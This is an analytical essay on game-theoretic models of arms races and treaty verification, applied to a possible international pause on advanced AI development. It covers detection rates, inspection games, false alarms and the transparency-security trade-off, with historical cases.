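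Some peaceful states will also be cheated. In every equilibrium where talk prevents an otherwise certain race, states that always arm sometimes do so against a rival that trusted them. Baliga and Sjöström see an example in the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. Hitler signed without intending to keep to it, and Britain, which knew his true strength was hard to assess, thought the risk worth taking. By contrast, they suggest that both sides may have been sincere when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban treaty of 1963. Their example of a Hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since the labels rely on hindsight.

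Talk cannot make promises of restraint credible when most states would gain by arming against an unarmed rival. Baliga and Sjöström say their results on communication do not apply where moving first brings a large advantage, because the game is then likely to be a prisoners' dilemma. This is a serious limitation for technology races, because the more decisive a race is, the more a state gains by arming against an unarmed rival, and the less its rivals can learn from its promises.

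### Restraint that a hostile state would not copy

A state's actions can persuade a rival when its promises do not. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd examined what states learn from each other's military build-ups. Some states in his model are greedy and want to overturn the status quo, while others seek only security. Each state is also either trusting or fearful, depending on whether it believes its rival is a security seeker or greedy. *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (Arlt, 2018), a review of such models, describes an equilibrium in which every state builds up its arms except trusting security seekers.

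A build-up in this equilibrium is real but weak evidence of greed. Suppose a state believes there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is greedy, a 30 per cent chance that it is a fearful security seeker and a 30 per cent chance that it is a trusting one. If the rival builds, only the first two possibilities remain, and the chance that it is greedy rises to 57 per cent. Two fearful security seekers will both build and so frighten each other further. If striking first brings an advantage, they may go to war. Jervis had attributed such spirals partly to leaders who did not understand them, but Kydd shows that they can occur without bias or error.

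In Kydd's model, a state can also reassure its rivals by refraining from building arms, which shows that it is not greedy. Weak states and those that would find a race or a war costly are especially likely to do this. Words alone did little to reassure Britain about Germany before the First World War. The Kaiser told a *Daily Telegraph* reporter that he was building his navy against Japan, but Kydd notes that this only made relations with Britain worse.

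How large does a concession have to be? Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version in which two states meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting are a fraction α of those of the second. At full stakes, a benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its rival. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if neither state cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone.

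Let t be the chance that the rival is benign, and suppose it is below a half, so that a benign state would not risk cooperating in a single meeting. If a hostile state cooperates in the first meeting to win trust, it gives up α, whichever kind of rival it faces. In return it has a chance t of exploiting a benign rival for 2 in the second. It will refuse if α is at least 2t. A benign state that cooperates first gains α against a benign rival and loses α against a hostile one, an expected loss of (1 − 2t)α. Its reward is a chance t of mutual cooperation worth 2. The first step therefore tells the two kinds of state apart if

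2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

A suitable first step exists at any level of trust above zero. Kydd uses this result to answer the "offensive realists", who hold that states can never learn enough about each other's intentions and must assume the worst. But the range of suitable steps narrows quickly as trust falls. When trust is 20 per cent, the first step can carry from 40 to 67 per cent of the later stakes. When trust is 5 per cent, the range is 10 to 11 per cent. Hostile states would be willing to imitate a step slightly below that range, and benign states would find one slightly above it too risky. Two governments that barely trust each other would therefore have to get the size of the first concession almost exactly right.

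Yoder and Haynes tested the model with people in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players recognised each other best when the first stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model implies, stayed unsure of each other even after the most credible signals, and did worse when trust was low to begin with. Laboratory players are not governments, which have staff to weigh the evidence. Even so, it would be hard for a treaty to overcome deep distrust through one well-judged gesture.

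Reassurance also takes time. In *Cycles of Distrust* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2012), a spiral of conflict eventually ends because both sides realise that it could easily have begun by mistake. Hostile acts are then no longer evidence that the other side is extremist, and one side tries a friendly act. A race that a single breakthrough could settle may not last that long, and it may offer no first concession small enough for a state to survive if its trust proves misplaced. A treaty of gradual concessions is therefore best made early, while a cheated state can still catch up.

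### Doubts about strength and staying power

Reassurance would achieve little if the states' aims really conflicted. *Arms races and arms control* (Kydd 2000) models this case, which Kydd called the hawk perspective. In the model, races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and are unsure whether at least one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. They bargain over something they can divide, such as territory, then choose how much of their income to spend on arms, and then bargain again before deciding whether to attack. Arlt reports that there is no race when each side knows the other's resources. When one side is unsure of the other's income and strength, a race can occur, but it never leads to war.

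Kydd concludes from this that arms control agreements are hard to reach in the very disputes where uncertainty could lead to war, and that a race may make war less likely by showing which side is stronger. On his view, a treaty that stopped the race too soon would leave each side still believing it could outlast the other. Better information about budgets and industrial capacity would do more good than declarations of peaceful intent.

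The argument is less convincing for a race to develop a dangerous new technology. Building more missiles costs money, but it shows that a state can keep competing, and both sides can bargain again afterwards. In a technology race, racing to show this may itself cause a disaster or put one side so far ahead that it no longer needs to bargain.

Fearon's point about incentives to misrepresent applies especially when states tell each other how strong they are. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of formal models, compares uncertainty about preferences with uncertainty about strength. If states know the balance of power and are unsure only how costly the other would find a war, they can divide the disputed resource in proportion to their strength, and every state will prefer this to fighting, however costly it finds war. If they are unsure of the balance of power itself, no bargaining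 procedure can guarantee peace. Strong states will accept only a large share, so weak states have a reason to pose as strong, and only some risk of war deters them from doing so. The same problem would arise in a treaty that gave the leader better terms than the laggard, since both would want to be taken for the leader.

A state may also prefer to hide its strength. According to *Conceal or Reveal*, a study of secret military capabilities, revealing a new capability can impress a rival but may also help the rival counter it. The choice depends on how unusual the capability is and how strongly the rival is likely to respond. AI capabilities are easier to hide than fleets or missiles. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellite images can help estimate a data centre's capacity but show little about which algorithms run there or what the resulting systems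 can do, especially if a developer keeps its best models for internal use.

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that states may create private information, which the arguments so far have taken as given. In the paper's model, two states start with no secrets and choose how much to arm before they bargain. Each has reasons to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this risks war.

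A model by Jackson and Morelli, which Arlt also reviews, helps to show why being predictable can be a mistake. Each state picks a high, middle or low level of arms without seeing the other's choice, and war follows if high meets low. If both always chose high, one could save money by dropping to middle without being attacked. If both always chose middle, one could do the same by dropping to low. If both always chose low, one could switch to high and conquer the other. Since no fixed choice is stable, each state varies its level at random, and war sometimes follows. A single exchange of information at the signing of a treaty would therefore not keep the states informed for long, because each would soon have reasons to become unpredictable again.

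### Which game is the race to superintelligence?

Katzke and Futerman argue that states can avoid most of these difficulties in the race to superintelligence. They call the race a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, and suspect that people who think cooperation is hopeless have a prisoners' dilemma in mind. Fearon notes that after the Second World War the prisoners' dilemma became a common model of arms races, with arms control as the cooperative outcome of repeated play.

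In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a state gets 10 if both sides show restraint, 1 if both race, 2 if it races while its rival shows restraint, and 0 if it shows restraint while its rival races. (The printed table matches the text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Showing restraint therefore loses a state 1 if its rival races and gains it 8 if its rival does not. By the formula given earlier, it needs to be only 1/9, or about 11 per cent, sure that its rival will show restraint. This is why they believe that even quite imperfect verification could support a treaty, and that the treaty would need little enforcement.

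However, this low figure holds only if a state loses very little by being exploited. Katzke and Futerman also say that a state would regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If that outcome were worth −20 instead of 0, the trust required would rise to 72 per cent. In another of their examples, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China is 20 per cent likely to build it if the United States does not. It considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it goes ahead. With these numbers, the United States would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

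Katzke and Futerman use this example to explain why a state might accept an existential risk. They then add the dangers of war and of concentrated power at home, which make racing less attractive and so lower the trust required. If building superintelligence carried a 40 per cent risk of some equally bad outcome, for instance, 60 per cent trust would be enough. The race may well be an assurance game and still require far more trust than 11 per cent.

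Two governments may not come to trust each other just by showing that they are rational. The states in Baliga and Sjöström's model are all rational and nearly all of them prefer mutual restraint, but they can still end up in a race. The number of governments that might think racing carries little danger matters more. If almost every government believed that winning could destroy it, and knew that its rivals believed the same, suspicion could not spread. At present, governments could easily hold very different views of the risk, and none can be sure what another thinks. Shared evidence about the dangers might therefore build more trust than a general pledge of restraint.

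If the race is a prisoners' dilemma, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so neither talk nor sacrifices made to show good faith can help. A treaty would have to reduce the gain from cheating, for example by making it likely that the other side would detect a secret advance in time to respond.

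## How likely must detection be to deter a secret advance?

*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much monitoring would deter a secret advance when a leading country and a follower have agreed to pause AI development. In its model, both countries have the same payoffs.

| What happens | Payoff to a state |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
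| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs use illustrative numbers. Each state values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at 4, and expects half the value of control, or 2, if both pause or both advance. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither state advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

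### When cheating becomes a bad bet

Suppose that the leader keeps to the pause while the follower secretly carries on. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The follower then gets 1.0 as well. If the leader does not find out in time, the follower gets 3.2. Compared with the 2.5 it would receive by complying, the follower gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches

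0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) = 32 per cent.

A finding is timely if it arrives within the response window, the time in which the leader can still answer before the follower's advantage is secure. In the model, this is the time the follower needs to catch up with the halted leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. Findings turn up at random, at an average rate of r a month, so the chance that none turns up in a window of w months is e^(−rw). Cheating is no better than complying if

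3.2e^(−rw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−rw)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2e^(−rw) ≤ 1.5, and taking logarithms gives

r ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

A 12-month window therefore requires about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, a finding takes 31 months to turn up on average, but the chance of one within the window is 32 per cent.

A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Monitoring at this level deters a follower only because it has so much to lose, and gives the leader little protection against one that is reckless or has miscalculated. To cut the follower's chance of success to 10 per cent, the leader would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many.

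The leader also has to guess what the follower stands to gain. If both states valued sole control of the technology at 10 instead of 4, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 32 to 54 per cent under the same formulas. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) considers the case where the evidence is noisy and the partner's payoffs are uncertain. It mentions one rough remedy, maximising "excess deterrence", which in effect leaves a margin for misjudging the partner.

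### What governments would pay

In the example, monitoring at a rate of r findings a month reduces each state's payoff by 27r. Each state's payoff is 1.5 higher under mutual restraint than in an open race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The monitoring needed to deter a follower with a 12-month window reduces each state's payoff by 0.86, more than half of what it gains from the treaty. Even at the maximum rate of 0.0556, a secret advance that began on the first day would succeed 51 per cent of the time, so these two states would never agree to enough monitoring to make a secret advance more likely to fail than to succeed.

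The required rate, 0.383/w, reaches the ceiling when w is 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the states could still monitor each other closely enough to deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than the treaty was worth.

The cost of 27, like the payoffs, is an assumption, and it covers only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. No one knows how often a real monitoring system would find evidence of a secret AI programme. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure by the strongest system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty, although weaker earlier systems had missed secret nuclear facilities. This is encouraging, but the record contains only a few known attempts at serious cheating and would not include any that went undiscovered.

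### Why the window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up. About 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the follower approaches the paused leader. The follower has to close the last of the gap mainly through its own research, which is slow.

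During the pause, both states stop developing more capable systems but keep adding compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI). The model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a state needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. If the follower complies for a year and then cheats, it is still the same distance behind but has twice the research capacity, so it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it cheats after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months.

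| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the treaty after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so the treaty is still barely worth having at month 18 but not at month 24. Cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to the critical 6.9 months. This decline in catch-up time is the "clock" of the paper's title. Inspectors who checked only that neither side had built a better model would miss it, because the capability gap stays the same throughout.

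The time until cooperation lapses depends on the states continuing to build data centres. A treaty that also capped compute would lengthen it, although the paper does not model this. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would lapse at month 10.9.

### What would make the treaty last longer

The date of 18.9 months is sensitive to the terms of the treaty and to the assumptions about the two states.

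| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control in an open race | 10.8 |

Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the amount of monitoring the states will pay for, so they can cope with a window of only 3.4 months. The limit of 31.8 months comes from the length of the pause, which is 36 months in the example. Beyond that limit, the leader will restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up, and the simple payoff table no longer applies. None of these versions comes close to the five-year pause in "Plan A", the proposal the paper uses as its test case.

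Shared safety research makes the treaty last longer by making the pause safer. Without a commitment to share this research, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. In the paper's simulation, matching the leader's research would cut the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by 32 per cent, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10 per cent risk raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, the states will pay more for monitoring, and the shortest window they can manage falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the treaty would still last longer if the increase were less than 27 per cent.

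This result assumes that the extra research makes only the pause safer. If the treaty fails, the follower returns to its own safety programme, but it would still know what it had learned, so a breakout or an open race would also be less dangerous. If the risk fell by 32 per cent in every case, a successful breakout would be worth 3.5 and an open race 1.4. The shortest manageable window would then rise to 12.6 months, and the treaty could not start. The truth probably lies between these extremes. As in the model by Stafford and colleagues, making a technology safer can make states keener to race for it.

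The treaty also depends on how dangerous governments believe a race to be. The paper's simulation puts the risk at 80 per cent if both states race at full speed, twice the figure in the game. A leader that believed this would rather let a cheating follower win than race against it. The follower would know that the leader's threat to restart was a bluff, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. In the simulation, safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the leader's threat becomes believable after 6.1 months and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. If racing carries a risk of only 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the first day, but the states have so little to gain from pausing that cooperation ends almost immediately. The treaty works best when governments think a race is very dangerous but still better than losing.

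The example also assumes that a follower wins by overtaking the paused leader, yet in the same simulation the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead. If the leader cheats instead, the example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If growing compute shortened that window as well, cooperation could lapse at month 12.4. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the treaty could work, so two states that expect each other to cheat will still race.

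### When the follower's speed is private

In the model, both states know how quickly the follower could catch up, but a real leader may be unsure. The analysis below is an inference from the paper's formulas, not one of its results.

Suppose that the follower is six months behind but could be either slow or fast. The slow type, which is the follower in the main example, needs 12 months to catch up. The fast type, which the paper considers separately, has as much compute as the leader and needs only 4.4 months. Deterring the fast type requires 0.383/4.4 = 0.087 findings a month, well above the ceiling of 0.0556. At that rate, each state would lose 2.35 to gain 1.5. The treaty could last until month 18.9 if the leader knew that the follower was slow, but there would be no treaty if it knew that the follower was fast.

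A leader that does not know may still sign a treaty that deters only the slow type, and accept that a fast one would cheat. Let p be the chance that the follower is fast. Against a fast follower that cheats, a leader that pauses gets 1.0 if it finds out in time and 0.6 if it does not, which comes to 1 − 0.4e^(−4.4r) on average. Signing is better for the leader than an open race if

1.5(1 − p) − 0.4pe^(−4.4r) ≥ 27r.

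Once it has signed, the leader must also prefer pausing to a secret advance of its own, which requires

(1 − p)(1.5 − 2.2e^(−12r)) ≥ 0.4pe^(−4.4r).

The first condition sets a maximum for r and the second sets a minimum. Both can hold only if p is no more than about 25 per cent. A leader that was 70 per cent sure of facing a slow follower would therefore refuse the treaty or break it, even if the follower was slow and willing to comply. A treaty that would work if both sides knew the facts can fail because of doubt about the size of a lead.

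States usually have an incentive to exaggerate their strength, but here the follower wants to look slow. A fast follower wants to mislead the leader so that it can sign a treaty too weak to deter it. A slow follower wants to prove that it is slow, and evidence about its chips and data centres would be more convincing than its word, since the two types differ in compute in this example.

Cheaper monitoring could partly replace this knowledge. If monitoring cost half as much, the ceiling would rise to 0.111 findings a month, enough to deter even the fast type at first. But the fast type's catch-up time would also shrink as compute grew, and the paper's formula implies that the treaty would lapse after about five months.

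Close rivals are hard to hold to a pause even when they know where they stand. If two states have equal capability, either can get ahead the moment it cheats, so a treaty's prospects depend on how long a lead must be before it becomes decisive. In the paper's example, no treaty is possible if a six-month lead is enough, but cooperation can last until month 12.4 if it takes a 12-month lead. In the models of racing by Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues, close rivals who know they are close also take the greatest risks when a small lead is decisive, so the states that most need a treaty may find it hardest to keep.

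### Findings that are wrong

The analysis so far assumes that every reported violation is real. Coe and Vaynman (2019) make the same assumption in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, where monitoring in their model can miss cheating but never reports cheating that has not happened. But *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* objects to saying that a system either "detects" a violation or does not, because real evidence comes in degrees. For example, a surge in power use at a data centre might come from a banned training run or from ordinary customers.

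The same difficulty arose over nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to support a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

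Game theorists have studied such problems since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on inspections. In an inspection game, as Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) define it in *Inspection games in arms control*, an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a condition for compliance that applies to any treaty of this kind. Without false alarms, the chance of detection must be at least gain/(gain + loss), where the gain is what a state wins by cheating successfully and the loss is what it suffers if the inspector catches it. A gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5 give the 32 per cent found above. With false alarms, the condition becomes

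chance of detection ≥ (gain + chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm)/(gain + loss).

False alarms weaken deterrence because a state has less reason to comply if it expects its rival to accuse it anyway.

In the AI example, a complying state would lose the full 1.5 if a false alarm restarted the race. A 10 per cent chance of such an alarm would raise the necessary chance of detection from 32 to 39 per cent. It would also make the treaty worth less, so the states would pay for less monitoring. Together, these effects would raise the shortest manageable window from 6.9 to about 9.8 months, and cooperation would lapse before month 8 instead of month 18.9. Cooperation could not start if the chance of a false alarm were above about 16 per cent. These figures are also inferred, on the assumption that the chance of a false alarm does not depend on the amount of monitoring.

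In practice, raising the chance of detection usually also raises the chance of a false accusation. An inspector who sounds the alarm on slighter evidence will catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent states. The best setting is the least sensitive one that still deters cheating, because a more sensitive alarm would only add false accusations.

### Why inspectors should commit themselves in advance

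False alarms also affect the inspector's incentives. Avenhaus introduces these incentives with the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Many passengers would not pay if nobody checked tickets, but if inspectors checked everyone, all would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines to cover their costs. If the fine is 20 times the fare, checking one journey in 20 makes paying and not paying equally expensive on average, and some passengers continue to travel without a ticket.

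An arms inspector who cares about compliance rather than fines can end up in a similar position. If a state always complies, inspections find no violations and sometimes raise harmful false alarms, so the inspector does better not to inspect. The state can then cheat without being caught. In equilibrium, the state cheats just often enough to make inspections worthwhile. Suppose that the benefit of catching a violation is ten times the harm from a false alarm, and that an inspection has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. The state then cheats 2 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of inspections of a complying state give a false alarm, and 6 per cent if 30 per cent do.

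Avenhaus and Morton Canty found that the inspector can avoid this in an "inspector leadership game", by always inspecting and announcing beforehand how sensitive the alarm will be. The state complies if the announcement is credible and the alarm is just sensitive enough to make cheating unprofitable. This is a reason to fix the standard of evidence and the inspection schedule in the treaty's text. A government that can skip inspections whenever relations are good, or decide afterwards what counts as proof, gives its partner a chance to cheat.

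Fewer inspections can, however, be a sign of better verification technology. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) analyses agreements with imperfect verification and no outside enforcer. It finds, among other paradoxes, that states use verification technology less often when it is better. With the AI payoffs, for example, if an inspection catches 40 per cent of violations, the inspector must inspect about 80 per cent of the time to give a 32 per cent chance of detection. If it catches 80 per cent, inspecting 40 per cent of the time is enough.

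The timing of inspections matters as well as their frequency. Avenhaus describes a facility that has a thorough inspection at the end of each year and one lighter inspection in between. Suppose for simplicity that both inspections are free of error. If the operator can see when the lighter inspection happens, the best time for it is the middle of the year, and an operator who starts cheating on the first day or just after the lighter inspection escapes detection for six months. If the lighter inspection is a surprise, the average time to detection falls to 37 per cent of the year. The penalty needed to deter cheating falls in the same proportion.

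These inspection models usually assume that the benefits of cheating grow steadily with time, but a state in a technology race may gain little until it catches up and a great deal afterwards. Inspections every six months would not stop a follower that needed 4.4 months and started the day after the inspectors left. As Daley notes, a system gives no warning if it discovers a banned training run only after the model exists and copies are in circulation. During a long pause, inspections would have to become more frequent as the response window shrank.

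### What to do after an alarm

Punishment is easier to design when there are no false alarms. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) model two states that agree to cut tariffs and punish cheating by temporarily raising them again. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments, and even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, but the punishment need not match the harm done to the other side.

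If evidence were perfect, an unnecessarily harsh punishment would do no damage, because no state would ever provoke it. But with false alarms, complying states will sometimes be punished too. If the punishment is permanent, a single mistake can end a treaty that both sides were keeping. A punishment that only slightly outweighs the gain from cheating still deters, and the parties can recover from an error.

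A state may also break a treaty without intending to. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson list imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. A laboratory that started a large training run without its government's knowledge would be a problem of control. Another government that detected the violation would be wrong to treat it as a deliberate breakout.

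How a state responds to a finding can help preserve a treaty. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1990) describe tacit bargaining as a third path between war and formal negotiation, one they consider especially relevant to maintaining treaties. After an ambiguous finding, a leader could resume a limited part of its programme and offer to stop again once the follower had explained itself. This would show the leader's willingness to race without immediately starting a race.

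*Agreements Have a Clock* allows only two responses to an alarm, to restart or to wait. Investigating before choosing between them would make false alarms much less harmful. If the first response were an extra inspection that imposed a loss of 0.1 on an innocent state and always cleared it, a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm would barely change the chance of detection needed for deterrence, which would remain about 32 per cent.

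But a cheating follower continues to advance during an investigation, so each month the investigation takes has the same effect as a month's delay in restarting. If the inspectors needed two months, cooperation in the main example would lapse at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. A treaty could give them two months at the start of a pause, when the follower is a year from catching up, and much less later on. The leader could also prepare its restart during the investigation, so that it could act on the day the inspectors reported.

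## Why do states refuse inspections, and what does the treaty record show?

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to limit their arms because the inspections that prove compliance can also reveal secrets that help the other side militarily. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. For example, a visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned missiles may also show how best to attack the base. They conclude that secrecy alone cannot explain why agreements are so rare, because a government that wanted to prove it was keeping a treaty could let a rival's inspectors go wherever they liked. Inspectors and their equipment are also usually cheap compared with an arms race, so expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

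### When spies and satellites are enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each period, the two divide something worth 1, such as the benefits of a disputed territory. A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, such as attacking or building up its own arms. Taking such action ends the game. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to try to arm. Under a deal, B promises not to try, and A gives it a larger share in return.

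In a closed deal, A relies on its own intelligence, including spies and satellites. In an open deal, B also gives A access, for example by admitting inspectors. A closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

Coe and Vaynman give no numbers, so the values in the table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now | 0.95 |
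| λ | Chance that one period's effort to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| k | Cost to B of one period's effort | 0.2 |
| S | What the two states together gain from a deal | 3 |
| W | B's payoff once it has the new arms | 15 |
| V | B's payoff if A catches it and the deal ends | 5 |

The condition compares the reward B expects to lose by cheating for one period (left side) with what it expects to gain (right side). B loses the reward if A catches it cheating, and also if the cheating succeeds, because its new arms then become obvious.

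With δ at 0.95, all present and future periods are together worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose that without a deal, a conflict would leave A with 12 and B with 5 and destroy the other 3. Cheating for one period is then worth −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.75 to B. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 3, or 0.285 + 2.565τ, where τ is A's chance of detecting B's efforts in each period. The gain and the loss are equal when τ is 0.465/2.565, so A's chance of detection must be at least 18 per cent.

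As in the AI example, monitoring that is just enough to deter gives little protection against a state that cheats anyway. If B kept trying, it would succeed before A caught it 38 per cent of the time. The necessary chance of detection also depends heavily on how fast B can arm, and would rise to 50 per cent if λ doubled to 0.2. Coe and Vaynman also describe a version in which both states can arm. If each were as tempted as B is here, the same gain of 3 would have to deter both from cheating, and each state would need a 47 per cent chance of detecting the other.

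If B had more than about a 32 per cent chance of success in a single period, even certain detection would not deter it, because B would too often finish before A could respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short and that a state makes only modest progress in each. This is a better assumption for battleships than for a technology that might advance suddenly.

### When inspectors learn too much

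If A's intelligence is not good enough for a closed deal, B can raise the chance of detection by allowing inspections. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, they would never need to be perfect, and some open deal would always be possible in the model, however tempted B was to arm, because B would gain from the deal and lose nothing by proving that it complied.

But inspections may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. A might then do better by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal, and it cannot commit itself not to. An open deal therefore also has to meet a security requirement. In the example, B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly. This gives it a 10 per cent chance of 15 and a 90 per cent chance of 5, which is worth about 5.8 after the cost of the attempt. B must get at least this much from a deal, so A can get no more than 14.2 of the total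 of 20. A would get 12 from a conflict without inspections. If inspections raise that above 14.2, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

Suppose A's own intelligence detects cheating 5 per cent of the time. Each further percentage point has to come from inspections, which raise A's payoff in a conflict and lower B's by the same amount.

| Gain to A in a conflict from each extra point of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection at which A would keep the deal |
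|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 16% |

The minimum level of detection needed to deter B rises because inspections weaken B in any conflict, which makes new arms more valuable to it. Once the gain to A exceeds about 0.104 per point, no level of openness satisfies both requirements, because inspections thorough enough to assure A that B is complying would leave B too exposed.

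Inspectors learn more of a state's other secrets when those secrets are kept near the sites they inspect. To check a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs, inspectors need access to a few large plants that hold few other secrets, but to check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might need access to many military bases. Inspections also threaten a closed society more than an open one, where newspapers already report much of what inspectors would see.

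In the model, without a deal, B stays closed to inspectors simply to protect its prospects in a conflict, even though everyone knows that it is arming. A state's refusal to admit inspectors therefore does not prove that it is hiding banned weapons.

### Saddam Hussein's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and dismantle its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It continued to obstruct some inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes it wrongly believed were still active.

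American intelligence could not have verified a deal without inspections. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors learned of the hidden parts only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

But full access would have put Saddam himself in danger. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. In recordings that American forces captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Coe and Vaynman, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed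 were to sites tied to Saddam's security.

The recordings are strong evidence that fear of exposure was one reason for Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off, but this is much less certain. They argue that enough inspectors could have established whether Iraq had disarmed, because an American-led team did so after the invasion. But that team worked in a country whose government had fallen. The United States was also already trying to overthrow Saddam, and might have wanted to do so even if it had known that he had disarmed.

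In the model, both states know how much an inspection would expose, but in this case Saddam's reason for refusing was itself private information. American leaders did not realise how much he feared inspections and took his resistance as a sign of guilt.

### Warships, soldiers and aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. The Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties capped the size, total tonnage and guns of these ships without inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and guns.

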